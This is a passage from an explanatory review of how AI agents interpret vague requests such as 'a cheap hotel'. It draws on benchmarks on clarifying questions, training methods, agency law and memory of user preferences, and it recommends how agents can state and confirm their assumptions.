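where task reward runs from 0 to 1 and λ is how much of it the user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. Zhang and colleagues use λ = 0.03 as an illustration. If a hotel worth 10 in the earlier example corresponds to the full reward, a question then costs between 0.3 and 0.9 on the hotel scale. Even a badly worded question about "cheap" would be worth asking if a complete answer is worth 2.1. If the user can easily swap hotels and the answer is worth only 0.5, the question has to be clear and necessary.

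Two professional annotators checked the formula by comparing pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators' choice of the more tiring one matched the formula's result in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference. They were reading simulated conversations, so the check doesn't show how a customer would feel.

The researchers then limited how many questions an agent could ask per task, not counting confirmations and identity checks required by the company's rules. They tested eight models in three customer service areas and one shopping task, with simulated users who revealed preferences only when asked. Without a limit, agents asked 2.84 questions per session.

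| Maximum number of questions | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of reward, in points out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The paper's headline figure, that agents kept 86–94% of the reward, looks better than the last column because agents earned much of the reward without asking anything. Limiting agents to one question lost half of the reward that questions added. But questions beyond the third added only about 1.8 points of reward per unit of cost, compared with 3.5 for the average model without a limit. Just telling agents to ask sparingly cut the cost by only 16%.

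The right limit on questions depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of cost as any other model. On telecom tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. At λ = 0.03, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

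Because a limit doesn't help the agent choose which questions to ask, Zhang and colleagues added a review. The model checks each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, then approves, replaces or blocks it. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. Without the record, the review made the questions slightly worse.

In the shopping task, the review sometimes blocked a question because it mistook the options listed on a product page for the user's preferences. A hotel-booking agent that has just seen eight prices might similarly conclude that it knows what the user means by "cheap". Requiring an evidence-based reason for every blocked question largely fixed this mistake in the shopping task. Missed questions were the larger problem there, since agents without a limit still discovered only 31% of the simulated shoppers'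 unstated requirements.

One comparison method, similar to the rule at the start of this section, asked a question only when the estimated information about the user's needs exceeded a threshold for the burden of asking. It earned slightly less reward than asking without a limit and didn't reduce the demand on the user's attention, probably because it measured how much the agent would learn rather than how much the outcome would improve.

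### Learning the value from paired conversations

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that difference with two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller has to arrive can help the agent choose between them, while asking which airline the traveller prefers would only reveal something about the traveller. Similarly, asking about breakfast wouldn't help the agent choose between hotels B, C and D if all three served it.

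CLEAT is a training method that estimates the gain directly. A simulated user has a hidden goal. From the same point in a conversation, the agent completes the task several times after asking a particular question and several times after carrying on as it normally would. The estimated value of the question is

average result after asking − average result after carrying on.

The result already includes any penalty the test sets for interaction. The agent may ask other questions when it carries on, so the estimate measures what this question adds beyond those. A small, separate controller model learns to predict these differences. In use, it scores a list of possible questions and asks the one with the highest predicted value, but only if that value is positive.

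The value of a question depends on the agent as well as the user. A question is useless if the agent is told "at most €85" and books D anyway, and it may be unnecessary if the agent has become good at guessing. Huang and colleagues therefore train the agent and the controller together and keep measuring the differences as the agent improves. When they stopped updating the controller early, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

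They tested the method with Qwen3-4B, another small open model. The method had the highest average score in all ten settings, though some of the differences were small.

| Test | Untrained model | Best other method | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning with hidden preferences | 26.7 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| Recognizing incomplete instructions | 65.7 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Airline customer service | 23.8 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
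| Telecom customer service | 20.0 | 24.2 | 24.9 |

The largest gain is in travel, which is also the closest to booking a hotel. The lead in telecom is less than one point, smaller than the variation between training runs.

Another experiment compared choosing which questions to practise during training by their predicted value with choosing them by how informative the answer would be. Choosing by predicted value gave better results in all six settings. In the airline and telecom tests, choosing by information was 3.3 and 2.0 points worse than having no guidance. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

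Of these four methods, CLEAT comes closest to the formula, but its training depends on simulated users because a live user can't go through the same conversation ten times. Each simulated user also needs a definite goal to score a booking against. If developers gave every simulated user an exact limit for "cheap", the agent would learn that asking always uncovers one, and it might overestimate the value of asking people who haven't decided.

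### Unclear instructions in agency law

Courts have long decided who bears the loss when a human agent misreads an instruction. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The legal sources below concern people and companies, not AI systems.

Even a booking service may not count as its customers' agent. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes a US case, *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, about a website where travellers named a price for a hotel room without choosing the hotel. The site accepted a bid only if it could get a room for less, and it kept the difference. Some customers argued that the site was their agent and should have told them it was doing this.

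The leading case on unclear instructions is *Ireland v Livingston*, a dispute over an order sent by letter, which the House of Lords decided on April 30, 1872. A later court summarized its rule in *Kinnear v. Powell*. If an instruction is ambiguous and the agent in good faith adopts a reading the words allow, the principal can't reject what the agent did by saying he meant something else. If the same reasoning covered vague words, a traveller who told a human agent to book "a cheap hotel" would probably have to accept hotel D, even if he had a limit of €85 in mind.

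In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia applied the rule to a document that set out what a company's agents could do. The document could reasonably be read as letting the agents make provisional contracts, which would bind the company unless it gave notice that it would not perform them. If the other side had relied on that reading and the company hadn't objected within a reasonable time, a jury could infer from the company's silence that it had agreed. A refundable booking with a stated assumption is similar because it stands unless the user objects, but a user who says nothing may not have read the message.

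In the United States, § 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, covers how agents interpret instructions. According to the text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), an agent's interpretation is reasonable if it matches a meaning the agent knows the principal gives to the words. If the agent knows of no such meaning, its interpretation is reasonable if a reasonable person in its position would understand the instruction the same way in context. That context includes the circumstances the agent has been made aware of and its duty of loyalty to the principal.

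The same order suits a purchasing agent, with the user's own standard for "cheap" ahead of the market's. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, adds that an agent must follow the principal's wishes as it reasonably understands them when it acts. A price the user called cheap three years ago may no longer be a good guide.

Under these provisions of § 2.02, when an agent must stop and ask depends on what is reasonable in the circumstances, and the principal can give further instructions at any time. We would naturally expect an agent to ask more readily if it can reach the principal within a minute and is about to make a large non-refundable payment than if it had to wait weeks for a letter.

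The legal test determines whether the principal is bound by a purchase the agent has already made, not whether asking first would have been worthwhile. Several readings of "cheap" could pass it. In the hotel example, a human agent who booked D in good faith might be fully protected, even though D had a 48% chance of being over the traveller's limit and one short question could have prevented the mistake.

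## What agents do with vague requests, and how users can correct them

AI agents rarely ask that kind of question. Wen and colleagues tested three research agents: DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. They removed or blurred some of the details in questions from three existing test sets, then counted how often each agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing.

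The edits imitated real omissions. Three junior researchers used DR Tulu for two weeks, and in 176 cases their final question included information missing from their first. The first question lacked a limit on scope, such as a place or period, in 45% of these cases, a precise term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%. The table shows what the agents did when a question lacked all such details. Each range covers the three test sets.

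| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When a question left out only the user's preferences, the closest case to an undefined "cheap", no agent asked for clarification more than 2.1% of the time.

Wen and colleagues scored the answers against the complete question. Average scores fell by 26% to 65% when all the details were missing, and by less when only the preferences were missing. The smaller drops were often not statistically significant. The citations stayed about as accurate as before, so the agents were giving well-supported answers to a different question. For example, one question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the surgery wasn't mentioned, DR Tulu wrote largely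 about patients who cough up blood, and its score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42. Similarly, a hotel confirmation can be accurate even if the user finds the room too expensive.

Stating an assumption didn't prevent answers from losing quality. In three of the four conditions, answers lost more quality when agents stated an assumption than when they didn't notice a gap in the request. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps agents overlook may be mild and easy to fill correctly, while the ones they notice are harder. The experiment also scored the first answer without letting the user object, which is the main benefit of stating an assumption.

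These tests used questions with missing information rather than vague words. Each question had a complete original version, so a user could have supplied the missing part if the agent had asked.

### More questions, but often the wrong ones

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) found similarly low rates of asking. Unless its prompt encouraged questions, the model Qwen3.5-27B asked about only 1.6% and 2.0% of the queries in two sets with missing details. Two people reviewed 100 of these queries and thought a question was needed for at least 96% of those from one set and all of those from the other. But the reviewers had an advantage over the model, because they saw the complete query beside the shortened one and so knew what was missing.

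Newer models ask more clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of simulated users. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. But only 24% of all 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to the user's requirements. When agents on the information-finding tasks did ask about an omitted requirement, the result met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases.

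Training can change how often agents ask. After the training that Huang and colleagues developed, a small model asked about 85.6% of incomplete instructions.

An agent that doesn't ask may still pick the right item by luck, so success rates are a poor measure of understanding. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents receive a request and first-person images, then select items on websites. On 28 tasks designed to call for clarification, four models reached the correct result in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, the agent chose while at least two readings of the request still pointed to different items. These requests were ambiguous, so each had one right item to check the guess against. A lucky guess is harder to recognize after a request for "a cheap hotel", because nobody has recorded which hotel was right.

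### Shopping with a customer who reveals things slowly

Real shopping conversations last longer than one question and one answer. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests whole conversations, using 3.28 million products from a large online retailer and about 1,200 scenarios. A language model plays the customer using a profile that the agent sees only partly. The customer may reveal a requirement late, reject a suggestion, change the budget or leave. A conversation succeeds if another model judges that, within 30 agent turns, it reached a purchase decision the customer could act on.

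GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the seven general models, at 71%, and the average was 54%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models would probably do better. An agent the researchers built for the purpose reached 82%.

The agents were better at asking customers about their needs than at using the answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, the general models averaged 1.37 for clarifying the customer's needs, 0.78 for keeping track of them and 0.67 for adjusting when they changed. Conversations that the customer abandoned scored only slightly lower than the others for clarification (1.25 against 1.43), but far lower for keeping track (0.23 against 0.98).

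A hotel agent could easily fail this way. If a user says, "€110 is fine if it's closer," the agent has to replace its limit of €100, search again and bring back hotel E, which it had already excluded. Yang and colleagues' agent keeps an explicit record of requirements, rejected products and earlier choices that a change has made obsolete. Without this record, its success rate fell from 82% to 61%.

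In some scenarios, labeled "ambiguous", the customer opens with a request like "something useful for my kitchen". Success averaged 57% when such a customer wanted a single item, compared with 72% when the customer named the item at the start. These scenarios are difficult because the customer's goal is hidden, but the profile contains it, so there is a definite answer to find. Profiles can also mark a budget as negotiable, which is closer to the vagueness of "cheap" than a missing size or color is. The product collection excludes travel, so none of the scenarios involves a hotel.

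### Customers who misspeak, change their minds and lose patience

In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) rewrote tasks from an online shop and two customer-service tests so that the simulated user's request misrepresents what the user wants. The rewrites cover eleven kinds of fault, including false assumptions, missing details and irrelevant chatter.

Vagueness is one of the eleven, so this benchmark does test vague words. The researchers make a request vague by replacing an exact value with a looser expression. But the exact value stays in the simulated user's hidden instructions, and the agent can learn it by asking a suitable question. The same is true of a request they class as missing information, in which a shopper who wants jeans under $20 asks only for "options that fit my budget". With that wording, 25 purchases match the request instead of 14, but the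 shopper still has the $20 limit in mind.

A typical user starts with 10 points of patience and loses 2 for each question and 4 for each rejected proposal. An agent can therefore ask five questions, or ask one and make two wrong proposals, before it has to submit its best guess. An impulsive user starts with 7 points, enough for three questions. Users may also change their minds without saying so, sometimes because the agent's question prompted them to reconsider.

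The table gives average scores out of 100 for agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Test | Agent that never asks | Agent that asks freely | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 52.5 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| Retail customer service | 49.9 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
| Airline customer service | 46.6 | 55.3 | 59.5 |

Letting the agent ask questions freely raised its score by just over two points in the shop, compared with almost 18 in retail customer service. One reason may be that, on average, only 36% of the shopping agent's questions concerned a requirement that was still hidden. When the user had left something unsaid, the agent earned 31 points of its score without uncovering everything and 19 points by uncovering everything. When the user had a change of mind that altered the right answer, only about 8% of the agent's failures were purchases that suited an earlier wish.

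Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 conversations with a commercial AI agent. Among those on which their two judges agreed, 23.7% contained a mismatch between what the user said and what they wanted. The conversations with a mismatch took more steps and received lower ratings. The sample covered general agent work, so the share among hotel bookings could be quite different.

### Users who have no limit yet

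The simulated users in these tests usually have an answer ready. In the separate study of limits on questions, Zhang and colleagues told their simulated shopper to answer from a list of facts, one per question, and to express no preference about anything else. Neither reply represents a person who would pay €110 for a better location but hasn't thought about it yet. A simulated user with looser instructions may make something up. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the users' answers added details not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task.

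Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, object to the whole assumption that users arrive with complete preferences. They argue that people often form preferences during the conversation, and that an agent has to help them do so. They divide product features into three types:

- A *search feature* is one on which the user can state a preference when asked, such as size.
- An *experience feature* is one the user can judge only after seeing examples.
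- A *credence feature* is one that needs an explanation first, such as the difference between two technical fabrics.

In a test of this, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after getting an explanation. The measure is lenient because any written answer counted, whether or not the person would have kept to it in a shop.

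The researchers use price as an example of a feature that people can state when asked. This weakens the objection for "cheap", because if users can name a limit, the agent may as well ask for it. But price was one of the ten features in the sweater study, and gender was the only one that all 25 participants treated the same way, so at least one participant couldn't state a price preference right away. Naming a limit may be harder for hotels than for sweaters, since what people are willing to pay depends on how much closer to the center they can stay for the money.

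In Saracay and colleagues' CoShop benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and then recommends five products. The shopper picks one based only on the preferences that the conversation has helped it form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but the shopper ended up with the right product only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions alone could reveal every preference and 27.7% when some required examples or explanations. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three product categories (clothes, films and books).

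The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they didn't explain technical features without being asked. Their descriptions of examples often repeated what the shopper already knew. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

CoShop only partly reflects the objection behind it, because its simulated shopper has a target product from the outset and gradually discovers which of that product's features matter. Once the shopper forms a preference, it never changes. A person torn between saving €13 and walking 700 metres less may have no such target, so the agent may have no preference to uncover yet. The proposed remedy still suits that person, because the agent can show real options and explain what the person would give up by choosing each one.

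### A price limit or a choice between two hotels

Suppose an agent has narrowed the search to hotels C and D. It could ask, "What is your maximum price?" It could also say, "D is €95 and 1.2 km out. C is €13 cheaper but 0.7 km farther out. Which suits you?"

The first question is short, and the answer goes directly into the price filter. It works well for users with a fixed budget, but others have to invent a figure before knowing what it excludes. Someone who says "€90" because it sounds reasonable will get C and never learn that D was available for €5 more.

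Users can answer the second question without giving a number, and the agent also learns something about how they weigh price against distance. A user who chooses D is willing to pay at least about €19 to be a kilometre closer, while one who chooses C is not.

But the agent can easily read too much into the answer. A user who chooses C may consider both hotels cheap and prefer to save money, so the choice doesn't mean that D is too expensive. A user who chooses D over C might also choose E over D, since E is 300 metres closer and costs only €15 more. If E is a serious candidate, the agent should include it.

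The wording may also influence the user's choice. "C saves €13" presents the cheaper hotel as a gain, while "D costs €13 more" presents the closer one as a loss. A neutral version would give each hotel's price and distance in the same form. For a stay of several nights, it should also give the total price of each, since a difference of €13 a night comes to €91 over a week.

An agent could sensibly combine the two questions by showing the hotels and asking the user to pick one or name a price limit. Users who have a budget can then state it, and the others don't have to make one up.

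### Learning a cut-off from corrections

Users shouldn't have to repeat this for every trip. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps written notes about each user. Before acting, it looks for a relevant note and asks a question if it finds none. If the result is wrong, the user corrects it, and the agent adds or rewrites a note.

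They tested this in a simulated shop with 20 users. The agent, based on GPT-4o, had to choose one of three products or buy nothing, so a random choice would be right a quarter of the time. Many of the wrong products had several features the user liked and one the user would not accept. After a round of learning, the agent took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the users' preferences, let the agent learn again and repeated the test.

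| What the agent could learn from | First test | Test after preferences changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Corrections helped more than questions in both tests, and using both worked best. Questions work less well when preferences change, because an agent with a confident note about a preference doesn't ask about it again and keeps acting on the old information.

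Liang and colleagues also show mathematically that when a user's preferences change, an agent that never uses corrections can keep making mistakes in a fixed share of its tasks, while one that updates its notes after the first mistake makes about one mistake per change. They assume that the correction reveals the right action. A price correction usually doesn't, because the agent can infer from "too expensive" that the price should be lower, but not by how much.

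The shopping test used features such as a camera's sensor type, which a product either has or lacks. Cut-offs on a scale need a slightly different note, so a hotel agent could store the range in which the cut-off must lie and narrow it with each comment. The table below shows what the agent could learn from different reactions.

| Reaction | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|
| "Nice and cheap," about D at €95 | The cut-off for "cheap" is at least €95 |
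| "Too expensive for a cheap hotel," about E at €110 | The cut-off is below €110 |
| "Too far," about C at 1.9 km | The cut-off for "near" is below 1.9 km; nothing about price |
| The user replaces D with F | Being a kilometre closer is worth at least €58 to the user |
| No comment on D | Very little |

Together, the first two reactions put the limit between €95 and €110, which is precise enough for most searches. Silence, in the last row, is the most common reaction to a booking. A user may say nothing because the hotel was fine, or because complaining about €15 wasn't worth the trouble. An agent that counts every silent booking as approval would gradually raise its limit for "cheap" to the price of its last booking.

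### When a learned limit doesn't carry over

A note such as "cheap means up to €150" can be right for one trip and wrong for the next. Liang and colleagues give a similar example about drinks. Their fictional user Kate says her favorite is Coke. When she is sleepy, the agent brings her Coke again, and she explains she prefers tea at such times. The original note was true but left out the circumstances, and the agent relied on it instead of asking.

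If an employer pays up to €150 for a hotel room, an agent may learn that limit from a year of work trips. When the same traveller asks for a cheap hotel for a private weekend, an agent that books the nearest room under €150 will choose F, at €130. But the traveller, who is now paying for the room, might consider only A to C cheap.

Buying a gift can also change what counts as cheap. Someone who buys €6 wine for themselves and calls it cheap may want to spend €20 on "something cheap" for a colleague. The agent can infer little from the buyer's own wine purchases about what they would be comfortable giving someone else, so asking about the budget is worth the interruption, even with a regular customer.

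A new city changes the comparison class. D's price of €95 is about 93% of the median in the example city. In a city where the median is €200, the same relative position would be about €185. Someone who wants a hotel that is cheap by local standards might accept that price, but someone who can't spend more than €100 could not. An agent should therefore store the relative position for "cheap" separately from any spending limit in euros, and adjust only the relative position to local prices.

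All of this requires notes that record the number along with who paid, what the purchase was for, and where and when it took place. Today's memory systems may not do this reliably. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on the simulated histories of ten users, whose preferences emerged gradually in conversations on more than 20 topics. Systems that linked related conversations extracted preferences more precisely than a simple search of old messages, but they still had trouble keeping a consistent picture of the user over time and across several topics. An agent with this weakness might apply a hotel limit to a restaurant, or keep using a limit the user had since corrected.

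Until memory improves, it is safest for agents to show the user an old limit as a suggestion. If the agent says "You called €90 cheap in Porto in May", the user can reply that the trip to Porto was for work.

### Choosing and confirming before payment

Whether users can catch a misreading also depends on how much of the purchase they do themselves. Saracay and colleagues describe ChatGPT Shopping Research, Perplexity Shopping and Amazon's Rufus as assistants that discuss the shopper's needs in a chat, search for products and recommend some for the shopper to choose from. If such an assistant interprets "cheap" too loosely, it does little damage, because the shopper can see the prices and skip the expensive items. If it interprets the word too strictly, the mistake is harder to detect, because the shopper doesn't know what the assistant left out.

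An agent that completes a purchase without asking for confirmation removes the user's last chance to check the order. In *PersonaCUABench*, on tasks that required an action, agents asked a question 78% of the time when the user had requested a review first, usually to confirm what they were about to do. They asked only 16% of the time when the user had told them to go ahead. Users who make a vague request can protect themselves by adding "show me before you pay".

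A confirmation request that gives just the hotel and price lets the user check only part of the agent's decision. If the agent asks "Book hotel D for €95?", the user can reject the price but can't see that the agent set a limit of €100 or that hotel E was available for €15 more. The user might therefore approve the booking when they would have preferred another hotel.

### What a stated assumption should contain

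A message that says "I found you a cheap hotel near the center" repeats the user's words and gives the user nothing to check. A more useful message would be:

> "I took 'cheap' to mean up to €100 a night, just below this city's median of €102.50, and 'near' to mean within 2 km of the market square. The best match is D, which costs €95 and is 1.2 km away. E costs €110 and is 0.9 km away. Shall I book D, book E or change a limit?"

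The agent should show the numbers it searched with, so that the user can notice a disagreement at once. For example, a shopper who saw "up to 300" could correct an agent that took "around 300 yuan" as a maximum, as agents often seemed to do in the basket tests by Li and colleagues.

Knowing the basis for the agent's number helps the user explain what is wrong with it. Someone who reads that €100 is just below the city's median can reply, "I meant cheap for the center," and the agent then knows to compare hotel D with hotels E to H instead of with all eight. If the basis is an earlier booking, the user can point out that their employer paid for it. Without a basis, the user can only say that the number is too high or too low, and the agent may repeat the mistake in the next city.

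The limit has to be easy to change. Naming E is more helpful than offering to "adjust your preferences", because it shows the user what the limit excluded and lets them correct it in one word. If the room is non-refundable, the agent should wait for a reply before booking. If the user can cancel for free, the agent can book D first and give the cancellation deadline in its message.

The message should mention only assumptions that could change the purchase. If only C and H have free rooms, the agent needs to tell the user that the choice is between €82 and €240, but it can leave out the limit for "cheap". A long list of harmless assumptions would make the important one easier to miss.

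The agent also has to decide how long a correction should last. If the user picks E, the agent should book it without further questions and record that, on this trip, being 300 metres closer was worth €15 to the user. It shouldn't conclude that "cheap" now means €110. If the user instead writes, "€110 is still cheap for me," the agent can save that as a cut-off, along with the city and the purpose of the trip.
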